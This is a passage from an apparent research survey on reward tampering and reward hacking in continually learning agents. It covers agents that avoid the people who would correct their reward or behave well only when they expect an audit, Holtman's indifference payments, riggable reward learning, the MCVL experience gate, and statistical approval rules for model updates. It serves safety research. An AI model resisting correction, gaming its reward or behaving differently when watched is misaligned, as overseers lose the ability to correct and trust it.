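An agent that leaves its reward function intact can still feed it false information. The realistic chess agent won't change its utility function, but the 2016 theorem allows it to alter the chess program to report a win. Suppose a coding assistant's present reward is 1 whenever the log shows that a user kept an edit. Deleting the undo events from the log would score very well by that function, so an agent that judged the plan by its present reward would approve it.

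Hibbard proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. In one example, the agent can observe a variable in its environment and earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts the variable's next value. If it keeps observing the variable, it can be sure of the answer on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, which gives an average of 0.875. It can also overwrite its observations with anything it likes, but it would then have to guess on every step and its average would fall to 0.5, so it leaves them unaltered.

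For this to work, the designers have to specify what they care about in terms the agent can match to something in its model. "Code without hidden bugs" would have to correspond to something the assistant has learned to represent. Continued learning makes this harder because an update can change the representation. Everitt and colleagues give an example where one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1) and its successor represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads those numbers would start rewarding the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. The operator would need to retest the reward function after each update to the model it reads.

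### An agent that refuses corruption may refuse correction

In the reverse example, the designers have mistakenly set the reward for rocks to +10, and a member of staff on the direct route is ready to change it to −1. If an agent that plans for changes walks past this person, it will end up bringing a diamond, worth 15 under its present reward. If it avoids the person without losing time, it can bring a rock and score 150. It would even accept a detour of 13 steps, since two steps of reward for a rock are still worth 20.

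In the 2021 paper's version of this case, the agent starts with a reward for rocks, and a user can correct that reward. The agent that plans for changes avoids the user and gathers rocks. The one that ignores changes gets corrected and gathers diamonds. A standard agent makes both objects valuable and gathers both.

The agent evaluates a corruption and a correction of its reward function in the same way, because either would lead to behaviour that the present function scores as worse. They differ in whether the new function is closer to the intended reward than the present one, which the agent never sees. Greater intelligence doesn't remove the problem, because a better planner is better at keeping the reward function it has. For instance, it might behave well whenever it expects an audit, so that nobody finds a reason to repair the function.

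Everitt and colleagues accepted the objection in 2016. They write that an agent with the wrong initial utility function will resist its designers' attempts to change it. An agent that is supposed to refine its utility function as it learns will have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops doing so. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers utility in the short run. The last two are particular problems for a system meant to keep learning.

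The objection is stronger for live products, because their operators know least about a reward's faults when they first deploy it. A rule that preserves the first version therefore preserves the one most likely to need repair. Cursor has had to correct Composer's reward at least twice. In the clarifying-question case, a realistic agent with the faulty reward would have counted the repair as a loss, since it removed a safe way to avoid penalties. A gate that scored new experience by that reward could also reject the examples meant to teach the corrected behaviour.

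The rule can still be attractive when designers have tested a reward thoroughly and worry mainly that outsiders will corrupt it, since they may then want the agent to resist changes. But if they also want to keep the power to correct the reward themselves, something other than the present reward must separate authorised changes from unauthorised ones.

### Paying the agent for its lost reward

An agent that ignores future changes is the simplest reply to the objection, though it may walk onto a harmful switch as readily as it walks past the user. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, proposes a more explicit form of indifference. The agent has a fixed container reward function, which refers to a payload reward function that authorised people can replace through an input terminal. Whenever they replace it, the container adds a single balancing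 payment:

(expected future reward under the old payload) − (expected future reward under the new one).

In the reversed rocks example, the agent expects 150 under the old payload and 15 under the new one. The agent receives an extra 135 if it is corrected, so its total is 150 either way, and it gains nothing by avoiding the person who corrects it.

Holtman tested this in a simulated car factory that runs for 25 steps. The first payload gives 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. After the agent's sixth action, people normally replace this payload with one that gives −2 for a petrol car. At each step the agent can build ten cars of one type, or build nine petrol cars and use the rest of its resources to lobby for a delay. Lobbying loses the agent 2 points, but each step of delay gains it about 10, the difference between ten petrol cars and ten electric ones. Without the balancing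 payment, the agent lobbied whenever lobbying had enough effect, and at the highest levels of influence people never replaced the payload. With the payment, it never lobbied.

A second simulation was less reassuring because the agent again benefited from delaying an update. If the factory kept building petrol cars after the update, people would eventually disable the equipment for making them. The agent never actually ignored an update, but the balancing term depends on the reward an agent with the old payload would have received, and the predicted loss of equipment reduced that reward. The agent lobbied when each attempt delayed the update by 0.4 to 0.8 steps, but not at the lower or higher values that Holtman tried.

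Indifference also makes the agent plan badly for changes it knows are coming. Until an update arrives, it acts as if the present payload will last for ever, which Holtman calls bureaucratic blindness. In one run, it stopped making cars so that it could install extra petrol-car equipment just before the switch to electric cars, and it never used the equipment. In another, it skipped maintenance on the electric-car equipment, which later broke beyond repair. Adding a penalty for neglected maintenance to the payload fixed that case, but the designers had to think of it first.

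### Learning the reward without steering it

Another reply is to have the agent treat its reward as something it is still learning about. An agent that wants to know what its designers intend has a reason to welcome their corrections. The danger is that the agent may influence the answer it is trying to learn.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever the parent says. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor earns 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change which reward function it should expect to end up with.

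Riggable learning can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother subtracts 1 point under either career. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father, even though asking her is the worse action for both a banker and a doctor.

The agent may also avoid asking. In a grid version, each move subtracts 0.1 from the score, and both parents would say "doctor". Until it asks, the agent's reward gives the two careers equal weight, so it can go straight to the banker's money and score 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it asked first, it would score at most 0.7. It therefore doesn't ask, even though it can predict the answer, and it scores −0.1 under the correct reward. An assistant that learned its goals from users' answers could likewise avoid questions whose likely answers would make its job harder.

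An agent that can't change the odds of ending up with each reward function can still have reason to change its goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess agent plays white or black, and before the toss the agent can reverse its goal so that it earns its reward when its opponent wins. The chance of ending up with either reward function remains 50%, but the agent will reverse the goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore look for a stronger property, uninfluenceable learning, in which facts about the world determine the reward and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts.

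The paper shows how to make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. For example, the agent might pursue the reward that people would have written down an hour from now if they had never switched it on. It can still forge a note from them, but the forgery gives it no evidence of what they would have written. In another grid experiment, the mother's answer was the correct one, and the father's was independent of hers. The ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 points but really earned 2.45, because the parents often disagreed. The counterfactual agent walked further to ask the mother and earned 5.0.

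This solution suits live products poorly. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and operators of live products do modify their rewards. Everitt and colleagues add that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update if people wouldn't have made it under the fixed policy used for comparison. That is a serious drawback when the update repairs a reward hack. Cursor, for example, changed Composer's reward because Composer was exploiting it. A harmless comparison policy might never have exposed the fault, so a counterfactual agent might have ignored the fix.

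### Leaving the decision with people

The remaining reply is to keep control of the objective outside the agent. The agent may screen its own experience by its present goals, but people decide when the reward function changes, and the agent's gate plays no part in that decision. In Holtman's design, people make these changes through an input terminal. For a coding assistant, it could mean keeping the reward formula, the timers and the training code where the assistant can't write to them.

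Barriers alone may not hold. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to keep working as agents become more capable, and models at OpenAI have already found ways around restrictions on their test environments. A barrier is safer when the agent has no motive to cross it, so barriers complement designs that remove the motive. Everitt and colleagues suggest one combination, in which an agent learns about its reward by an uninfluenceable process but ignores the possibility that people will change that process. People can then replace the process if the learning goes wrong, and the agent has no reason to stop them.

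Indifference has drawbacks here too. An agent that doesn't care who controls the terminal has no reason to defend it against an intruder, so the operator has to check who is making each change. The agent also won't object when authorised people make a mistake. In Holtman's factory, if they restore the reward for petrol cars despite the risk to the climate, the agent will go back to building them.

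## Can an agent screen its own experience before learning from it?

Even when people keep control of an agent's reward function, the agent can use its current goals to choose which experiences to learn from. Opryshko and colleagues implemented this idea in Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), which decides whether each new transition may enter the replay buffer. In seven small simulated environments, MCVL avoided reward hacks that ordinary learners did not. However, a much simpler method did equally well in five of the seven, and none of the environments involved real users or a language model.

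### Two copies for every surprise

MCVL extends an ordinary learner that has a replay buffer, a reward model and a value function. It handles each new transition in four steps.

1. It compares the observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If they differ by less than a threshold, the transition goes straight into the buffer. In the gridworlds, where rewards ranged from −1 to 1, the threshold was 0.05.
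2. If the difference is larger, MCVL copies the agent twice and trains both copies for the same number of updates. One copy learns from the present buffer, and the other learns from the same buffer plus the new transition.
3. It runs both copies from the same starting situations, in a model of the environment, and scores what they do.
4. It keeps the transition if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other copy. Otherwise it discards the transition and resets the environment.

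The score for a run of n steps is

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ,

where r̂ₜ is the reward model's prediction for step t, Q is the value function's estimate of everything from step n onwards, and γ again makes later reward count for less. Both estimates come from the live agent and stay frozen during scoring. A copy that had trained on a hack would already value the hack, so its own estimates would be no use for judging it.

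Opryshko and colleagues designed the Box Moving environment to demonstrate the gate. The agent walks up and down a corridor, and stepping on an arrow pushes a box in the arrow's direction. The designers want the box to go up. After pretraining, a faulty cell at the bottom starts giving a reward of +5 whenever the agent steps on it, but to collect this reward repeatedly, the agent has to keep stepping on a down arrow.

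Suppose each push up earns 1, each push down earns −1, γ is 0.95, and only the first 30 steps count. An agent that pushes the box up on every step earns a discounted total of 15.7. One that alternates between the down arrow and the faulty cell earns an observed total of 30.2, so an ordinary learner switches to the hack. But the live reward model learned before the fault appeared and still predicts 0 for the bottom cell. It therefore gives the hacking copy a score of −8.1, and the gate rejects the transition.

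One transition among thousands would normally change a copy very little. In the standard gridworld settings, the buffer holds 10,000 transitions, each update uses 32, and each copy trains for 5,000 updates, so a given transition would be sampled about 16 times. MCVL adds the new transition to every batch, so the copy trains on it 5,000 times. The forecast therefore shows roughly what would happen if such experiences became common. This helps the gate catch transitions that are harmless one at a time but harmful in bulk, provided they are all of the same kind. Two kinds of experience that do harm only in combination could still get past the gate, much as OpenAI's separate changes to GPT-4o each looked fine in isolation.

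### What the guarantee covers

Call the copy that learned from the new transition π⁺ and the other copy π⁰. Write Ĵ for the evaluator's score and J_int for the total intended reward, as before. Suppose the evaluator is never wrong by more than ε about either copy. If learning from the transition would lower the intended total by more than 2ε, MCVL is certain to reject it, because

Ĵ(π⁺) ≤ J_int(π⁺) + ε < J_int(π⁰) − 2ε + ε

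= J_int(π⁰) − ε ≤ Ĵ(π⁰).

The same argument in reverse shows that MCVL never rejects a transition that would raise the intended total by more than 2ε. When the change is smaller, MCVL can accept a transition that lowers the total or reject one that raises it.

The size of ε depends on the reward model and the value function. If the reward model is never wrong by more than ε_R, the value function is never wrong by more than ε_Q, and the scoring runs use the environment's true dynamics and are numerous enough to average out chance, then

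ε ≤ ε_R(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿε_Q.

In the usual gridworld settings, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, so γⁿ is about 0.215. With a reward error of 0.02 and a value error of 0.5, the bound is 0.02 × 15.7 + 0.215 × 0.5, or about 0.42. Only true losses above about 0.84, twice the bound, are sure to be caught. This guarantee is fairly tight, since the highest possible discounted total is 20 when rewards are between −1 and 1.

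Most of the error comes from the reward model. Extending the scoring runs from 30 steps to 100 would lower ε only to 0.40, but halving the reward error would lower it to 0.26.

However, ε_R is the reward model's largest error relative to the intended reward in any situation, including the hack itself. If the model is wrong by 1 in a single situation, the bound on ε rises to 15.8. The theorem then guarantees detection only for losses above about 32, when the best and worst possible totals differ by only 40. So the guarantee is strong only if the reward model already gives roughly the right value to a hack that the agent may never have seen.

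Opryshko and colleagues point out that the real comparison is probably more accurate than this, because the same evaluator scores both copies from the same starting points and many of its errors cancel. That is true where the copies behave alike, but an error about the faulty cell in Box Moving wouldn't cancel, because only the hacking copy goes there.

The guarantee also covers only one transition at a time. Ten accepted transitions that each cause a loss of 0.8 would all satisfy the guarantee, but together they could cause a loss of 8.

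### Results in seven small environments

Four of the test environments are gridworlds. For the other three, Opryshko and colleagues added a faulty source of reward to robot-control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

| Environment | Intended goal | What raises the observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Push a box up a corridor | A cell at the bottom that pays +5 |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without using a forbidden shortcut | Taking the shortcut when the supervisor is away |
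| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Collect diamonds | A switch that makes rocks pay +10 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Holding the arm in one small region for 15 frames, which pays +50 once |
| Ant | Make a legged robot run forward | Running fast and landing hard, which upsets a sensor |
| HalfCheetah | Make another robot run forward | Running fast with its front end close to the ground |

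The experiments compared MCVL with three other agents, running each ten times with different random seeds. The base learner used the same algorithm as MCVL without the gate. This was DDQN, a form of Q-learning, in the gridworlds and TD3, a method for continuous movements, in the robot tasks. The oracle trained on the intended reward, which MCVL never received. The frozen agent stopped learning after pretraining.

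The base learners learned to hack, while MCVL's final performance was comparable to the oracle's in all seven environments. In the robot tasks the frozen agent did much worse than both, so MCVL didn't succeed just by blocking all learning. In three of the gridworlds, MCVL reached good performance sooner than the oracle. Opryshko and colleagues suggest that rejecting transitions that cause big early changes in behaviour may act as a kind of curriculum.

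A variant of Box Moving tests for false rejection. Opryshko and colleagues moved the +5 to where collecting it doesn't interfere with pushing the box up. The gate admitted every transition, and the agent learned the best policy. But in HalfCheetah, MCVL finished slightly below the oracle, possibly because it rejected some useful transitions, though the difference was within the margin of error.

Ten runs can show that the method usually works, but not that it works reliably. Even if all ten runs in an environment succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. The published results measure performance, so they don't show how often the gate made false acceptances or false rejections.

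### Which parts of the check matter

Opryshko and colleagues tried several variants of the gate in Box Moving. The variant that uses the least compute compares the agent's policy before and after a single update, and it didn't reliably prevent hacking. One update hardly changes what the agent does. Its behaviour changes only after the value function assigns the hack a higher value than the alternatives, and by then the evaluator rates the hack higher too. Longer forecasts that were still too short slowed the hacking but didn't stop it.

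The second copy is also necessary. An early version trained only one copy, with the new transition, and compared it with the present agent. The copy sometimes scored higher because it had trained for longer, and the gate let the hack through. Another early version used much shorter scoring runs, which favoured a hacking copy that stayed where it was over a non-hacking copy that had to cross a few low-reward situations to reach a better situation.

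Discarding a rejected transition worked better than replacing its reward with a large penalty. The penalised transitions built up in the buffer, and both copies learned from them to avoid the hack. When another hacking transition arrived, the copy that trained on it no longer learned to hack, so the gate had nothing to detect. In Wong and colleagues' first round of language-model experiments, penalties often worked better than discarding, but the monitors in those experiments looked at answers directly and didn't depend on a forecast.

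Another variant skipped the forecast and discarded every transition with a surprising reward. It never reached the best performance, because some surprises are useful. Checking every transition gave about the same results as checking only the surprising ones.

Without pretraining on clean data, the gate gave no protection, and MCVL hacked just like the base learner. With 100 pretraining steps some runs avoided the hack, and with 300 all of them did, even though most agents hadn't yet mastered the safe version of the task. The evaluator apparently has to match the designers' goals only roughly, at least in an environment this simple.

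These checks take a lot of compute. In each gridworld, one check uses as many training updates as the agent's whole training run after pretraining. In the robot tasks, MCVL took 1.8 times as long as the base learner on Reacher, 3.0 times as long on Ant and 4.2 times as long on HalfCheetah. The slowdown was this small only because checks were rare. If an update in a forecast takes about as long as an ordinary training step, the extra time on Ant is enough for about 100 checks in a million steps.

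### Does the gate add much to a frozen reward model?

Much of the protection may come from the reward model rather than the gate. To test this, Opryshko and colleagues removed the gate, froze the reward model after pretraining and let the agent keep learning from every transition. The agent trained on the frozen model's predictions instead of the observed rewards, so a newly discovered bonus had no direct effect on its learning.

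This simple method matched the oracle in five of the seven environments: Box Moving, Rocks and Diamonds, and all three robot tasks. In those five, the forecasts and extra hours of training added little to what a frozen reward model could achieve.

In Absent Supervisor, nine of the ten runs with the frozen reward model ended below the oracle's worst run. The supervisor was always present during pretraining but was away half the time afterwards, so the model had to predict rewards for situations it had never seen. Its predictions must have been poor, because the agent also earned little observed reward. MCVL starts with the same reward model but keeps updating it on the transitions it admits, which probably corrected these errors.

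The frozen model also failed in Tomato Watering, where observed reward rose sharply while true performance fell. MCVL prevented the hack there, but only when its scoring runs used a model of the world that tracked the real state of the tomatoes. An agent with no gate has no scoring runs, so it has no way to use this world model. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of the gate from that of the better world model.

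That leaves one environment in seven with clear evidence for the gate itself, though there are weaker signs elsewhere. In one Ant run, the agent with the frozen reward model found errors in that model and drove its predicted reward far above anything achievable, while its true performance collapsed. In HalfCheetah, three runs with the frozen model finished below the oracle's worst run, compared with one for MCVL. In Ant, the figures were three and two, which is no real difference.

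An operator should probably try the frozen model first, since it needs almost no extra compute. Its main weakness is that it can't learn to value anything new. If programmers began to appreciate a new kind of edit, a frozen model would keep giving it the old value. MCVL could learn the new value if doing so didn't lower the agent's score by its current standards. None of the seven comparisons introduced a worthwhile new source of reward after pretraining, so they couldn't show how much this advantage matters.

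### Staying close to a safe policy instead

Another way to limit reward hacking is to keep the agent's behaviour close to a policy that the operator already trusts. *Correlated Proxies* proposes a method of this kind. The agent maximises

J_obs(π) − λD(π, π_ref),

where D measures how much the situations and actions that policy π leads to differ from those of the trusted policy π_ref, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Language-model developers already use a similar penalty, but theirs compares only the probabilities of actions. *Correlated Proxies* argues that it should also count the situations those actions lead to, since a small change in behaviour can take the agent somewhere very different.

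The right penalty strength depends on how well the observed reward tracks the intended one under the trusted policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the theoretical value as λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the observed reward and r is its correlation with the intended reward. The penalty strength is 0.87σ at r = 0.5 and 0.44σ at r = 0.9. An operator who never sees the intended reward has to estimate r, for example from audits.

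Unlike MCVL, this method doesn't need to forecast the effect of each transition. But a penalty strong enough to stop a hack may also stop the agent from improving. Suppose the trusted policy earns an observed total reward of 10, the best honest policy earns 15 and a hack earns 120. The honest policy is at distance 1 from the trusted one, and the hack is at distance 3. After the penalty, the honest policy scores higher than the trusted one only if the penalty weight λ is below (15 − 10)/1 = 5, and higher than the hack only if λ is above (120 − 15)/(3 − 1) = 52.5, so no value of λ works. If the hack earned only 20, any λ between 2.5 and 5 would work.

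Opryshko and colleagues checked whether a suitable λ existed in their four gridworlds, using two measures of distance and two ways of turning the agents' value functions into policies. In Rocks and Diamonds, no suitable λ existed in any of the ten runs under any combination of measure and policy. Depending on the combination, a suitable λ existed in zero to six runs in Box Moving, zero to three in Tomato Watering, and four to ten in Absent Supervisor.

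This test only checked whether the penalty could rank three fixed policies correctly. Nobody trained an agent with the penalty in these gridworlds, and such an agent might have found a different policy that did well. The trusted policy was also just the pretrained agent. *Correlated Proxies* used more suitable trusted policies, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and the penalty improved true reward in all four realistic settings, which included traffic control and training a language model from human feedback. The penalty is therefore a sensible choice when the current policy is already good and the operator wants small improvements. It is much less suitable when the agent still has a lot to learn or when a hack can earn many times more reward than doing the task as intended.

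### When the evaluator already rewards the hack

MCVL can stop a hack only if its evaluator scores the hack below honest behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If the reward model has learned that boosts are valuable, collecting another one isn't surprising, and the transition enters the buffer unchecked. A check wouldn't stop it, because the copy that collects more boosts gets the higher score.

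The same would probably have happened with several hacks found in real products. Meta's training data already linked goodbyes with hearts, so a reward model trained on those data would have rewarded more goodbyes. An evaluator that had learned Composer's faulty reward would have given a higher score to a copy that asked more questions. Cursor's training code discarded the broken tool calls, so they would never have reached such a gate.

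MCVL might have done better with the GPT-4o update, because a reward model from before OpenAI added the thumbs ratings could have scored flattering replies lower. But the same gate would have resisted the new reward even if that reward had been an improvement.

MCVL is best suited to catching a reward that suddenly appears where the model predicted none, such as when a logging fault records every edit as kept. It could miss a gradual change. Suppose the observed reward for some behaviour rises by 0.04 at a time, and the reward model catches up after each rise. With a threshold of 0.05, no single transition triggers a check, but after 25 rises the model's predicted reward for the behaviour is one point higher than at the start.

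Language-model experiments confirm that the hacks left after screening tend to be ones the screen can't detect. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), researchers filtered out every detected hack, and the models still hacked, but almost always in undetectable ways.

### What a live product would lack

The clean seed data would be hard to reproduce. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues built a safe version of each environment with the hack removed, which required knowing the hack in advance. The robot tasks needed no safe version, because random movements were unlikely to trigger the faults. A language model that chose its words at random would also be unlikely to find a hack, but it would produce nothing worth learning from. An operator could use carefully audited logs instead, if the auditors could recognise the hacks.

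Scoring a copy is an even greater problem because MCVL has to predict what would happen if that copy were in use. In most of the tests, it did this by running the copy in the true environment. Opryshko and colleagues replaced the environment with a learned model only in Box Moving, where a model trained on 50 episodes of random behaviour was enough for the gate to work. For a coding assistant, the equivalent model would have to simulate how programmers would react to edits that nobody has written yet.

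MCVL also resets the environment after each rejection. Without a reset, the gate sometimes missed a second hack in the same episode, because the buffer no longer contained the steps that led up to it. An operator can't return a user's project to its starting state after every rejection, but Opryshko and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead stop learning until the end of the episode, which for a coding assistant might mean the rest of the session.

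User feedback is also much noisier than the rewards in these tests. In the reward formula for Cursor's completion model, the reward is 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion and −0.25 if the user rejects it. If the chance of acceptance is 30%, the reward model's best prediction is the average, 0.05. Even that prediction would be wrong by at least 0.3, so a threshold of 0.05 would trigger a check on every suggestion. An operator could compare averages over groups of similar suggestions, but nobody has tested whether MCVL can judge groups.

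The number of checks would be a serious problem even without this noise. Checking one transition in 10,000, about the rate the Ant figures imply, would mean 40,000 checks a day at Cursor's 400 million daily requests, and each check would require training two copies of the model. The networks in these experiments had only two hidden layers of 128 or 256 units each, so they were easy to copy and retrain.

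Finally, the gate became less reliable when the environment differed more from the pretraining data. In Absent Supervisor, increasing the number of supervisors from one to ten didn't change how the task worked, but the gate detected harmful transitions less consistently because the networks handled the unfamiliar input badly. Opening up a new route to the goal also made detection less reliable. A product's users and their projects change all the time, so an operator would have to keep testing the evaluator on recent data.

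### Cheaper versions for language models

Opryshko and colleagues presented MCVL at a conference in August 2026. No independent team seems to have replicated the results, and nobody seems to have published a version for language models. But other researchers have developed methods that use less compute to estimate what a model will learn from a piece of experience.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, consider it impractical to retrain without each record in turn when an agent learns as it goes. They instead compare the direction in which a record would push the weights with the direction that would raise the agent's reward, and discard the record if the two point in opposite directions. This filtering sped up learning and raised the final reward on a range of standard tasks.

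This calculation covers only the current round of training, so it has some of the short-sightedness of MCVL's one-step variant. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) extended it over several rounds in *RL-IF*. In a spacecraft-landing game, they found experiences that looked harmful at first but helped the agent in the long run. With their filter, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model also learned to avoid toxic text more than three times as fast as it did with standard training.

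The estimates are still rough. When Liu and colleagues removed sets of records and retrained the agent, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was only about 0.2 in the two robot tasks they tested. That may be enough to speed up learning, but it is weak evidence for blocking any particular record. These filters also score experience by the training reward, so a transition that teaches the agent a hack that earns high reward would score especially well. A trusted evaluator's score could replace that reward, which would make the method an approximation to MCVL that needs less compute.

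Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, come close to this. They discard a language model's attempt if learning from it would make the model worse at reproducing a set of worked solutions that people prefer. Across five models and three sets of questions, this filter raised the share of exactly correct answers by 3 to 13 percentage points compared with the same training without it. The check covers only the next training step, but the preferred solutions come from outside the agent and don't change as it learns. The experiments tested the filter on flawed reasoning, though, not on a planted loophole.

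Clean data can also restrict the updates themselves. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained a three-billion-parameter model briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions in which its weights changed. They then restricted later updates to those directions. On mathematics problems with a loophole, ordinary training led to hacking within about 50 steps, and after two passes through the data the model's true reward was 0. With the restriction, it was between 0.51 and 0.53. This is a preliminary result from one small model. The two looser versions of the restriction stayed free of hacking only until about step 200, so they may delay the problem without preventing it. The restriction could also stop a deployed agent from learning skills that the clean examples didn't cover.

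Forecasting the effects of training would take the least compute if it only required reading the data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this can predict which datasets will make a language model misbehave in ways such as deception or flattery. The best method combined a model's reading of the dataset with simple statistics about past training runs. It had an 80% chance of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one, but removing the examples it flagged had no clear benefit in open-ended conversations. Models that had to predict how training would affect their own behaviour did worse than chance. MCVL instead trains the copies and measures what they do, which is why it needs so much compute.

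## How much evidence should a new version need before it replaces the old one?

Screening each experience can't catch every harmful update, so an operator also needs to compare each finished candidate with the version it would replace. A rule that accepts any candidate that isn't clearly worse can let small losses add up. If each update can be one percentage point worse than the version before it, ten updates can lower performance by ten points even though every candidate passed its test.

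### How a product can decline one approval at a time

Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same problem in medical software, which developers can change much faster than drugs.

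The simulated software sorts patients into sick and healthy. Its sensitivity is the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. A candidate is acceptable compared with a reference version if it is better on at least one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other. This margin lets a developer trade a small loss on one measure for a gain on the other, but it also allows both to decline over successive updates. In one simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Every candidate was acceptable compared with the one before, yet every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

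Feng and colleagues compared six approval policies over 50 runs of each simulation. The table shows the average sensitivity of the approved version at the end of a run. In the first simulation, candidates steadily got worse. In the second, they improved for a while, then alternately declined and improved.

| Policy | What a candidate has to show | Steady decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
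| Fixed | Nothing can replace the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Nothing | Falls to chance | 71.1% |
| Reset | Acceptable compared with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | Acceptable compared with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Acceptable compared with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | The same, with more tests allowed after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

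Most operators would probably write the Reset rule first. Under steady decline, it approved about nine updates, and sensitivity fell by seven points. Baseline prevented that decline. In the other simulation, however, it allowed the product to get worse again after improving, as long as the product still compared well with the weak first version. Comparing each candidate with every approved version avoids both problems.

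BAC also limits the expected number of bad approvals, to 0.2 in any 15 consecutive rounds in these simulations, but it delays good updates. When the developer retrained the software on a growing dataset and most updates were good, average sensitivity over the whole run was 92.2% under Blind and 82.5% under BAC. Both ended above 95%, so the delay did little lasting damage, but patients would have had worse software in the meantime.

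### Why a higher score isn't enough

Accepting only candidates that score higher than the incumbent prevents gradual decline if the scores are exact, but scores from a small test are noisy. Suppose the incumbent and the candidate each have a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. On a 40-question test, the candidate will score higher about 45% of the time. Even a candidate whose true accuracy is 5 points lower will score higher about 29% of the time.

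*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models that revised their own instructions, using a test set of 40 questions. When no real improvement was available, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. In a separate audit on 120 questions, 72% to 100% of these changes brought no improvement, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

Requiring good results on two test sets gives only some protection against accepting an edit by luck. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent edits the instructions and software around a fixed model. The gate accepts an edit if the score falls on neither test set and rises on at least one. If ties are rare, an edit with no real effect on performance has about a one in four chance of passing. Every final version scored higher on both sets, with overall gains of up to 40.6 percentage points, so luck is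 unlikely to explain all of the gains. But the gate had used both sets to choose the edits, so those scores probably overstate the improvement.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a stricter test for new policies. The user chooses a minimum level of performance and an error probability δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the logged data to find one promising policy and the rest to test it once. It calculates a lower bound on the policy's true performance, with confidence 1 − δ, and returns the policy only if that bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the operator keeps the old policy.

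The split matters because searching through many policies tends to find one that did well on the search data by luck. If the algorithm tested just two policies on the same data and returned either one that passed, its chance of a mistake could be as high as 2δ. The algorithm instead tests only one policy on the reserved data, and luck during the search doesn't help it pass.

The method can test a candidate before any user encounters it, by reweighting results from the old policy. If the candidate would choose a recorded action with probability 0.6 and the old policy chose it with probability 0.4, the result counts 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times. These ratios multiply across actions, so the result of a task with ten such actions counts about 58 times, and a few lucky tasks can dominate the estimate. In a simulation with similarly uneven data, the safest of the three bounds that Thomas and colleagues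 tried made no errors in 100,000 trials, but it was so conservative that approving a good policy would take much more data.

The guarantee weakens with repeated use. The original paper gave 2δ as the limit on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. At δ = 0.05, the limit reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. With an update every five hours, that would take just over four days.

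### Dividing one error budget among many tests

The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) deals with this by giving all future tests a shared error budget. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, calls it a statistical descendant of Schmidhuber's program, which could rewrite itself only after finding a proof. SGM instead accepts strong statistical evidence, in these steps:

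1. A quick screen picks out a promising candidate, using data that will play no part in the final test.
2. The operator freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the measure of success and the test itself.
3. The operator reserves part of the error budget for this attempt. Even if the candidate fails, that part is spent.
4. Both versions attempt the same newly drawn tasks, and the operator records each pair of results.
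5. The candidate replaces the incumbent only if the evidence passes the threshold for this attempt. Otherwise the incumbent stays.

Running both versions on the same tasks prevents either from looking better because it got easier ones. Tasks where both succeed or both fail don't favour either version, so the evidence comes from tasks where only one succeeds.

With a lifetime budget of 0.05, the operator can run attempt k at the level

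α_k = 0.05 / [k(k + 1)].

This allows a 2.5% chance of false acceptance at the first attempt, 0.83% at the second and 0.045% at the tenth. These levels add up to 0.05 however many attempts follow, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1). The sum over the first K attempts is therefore

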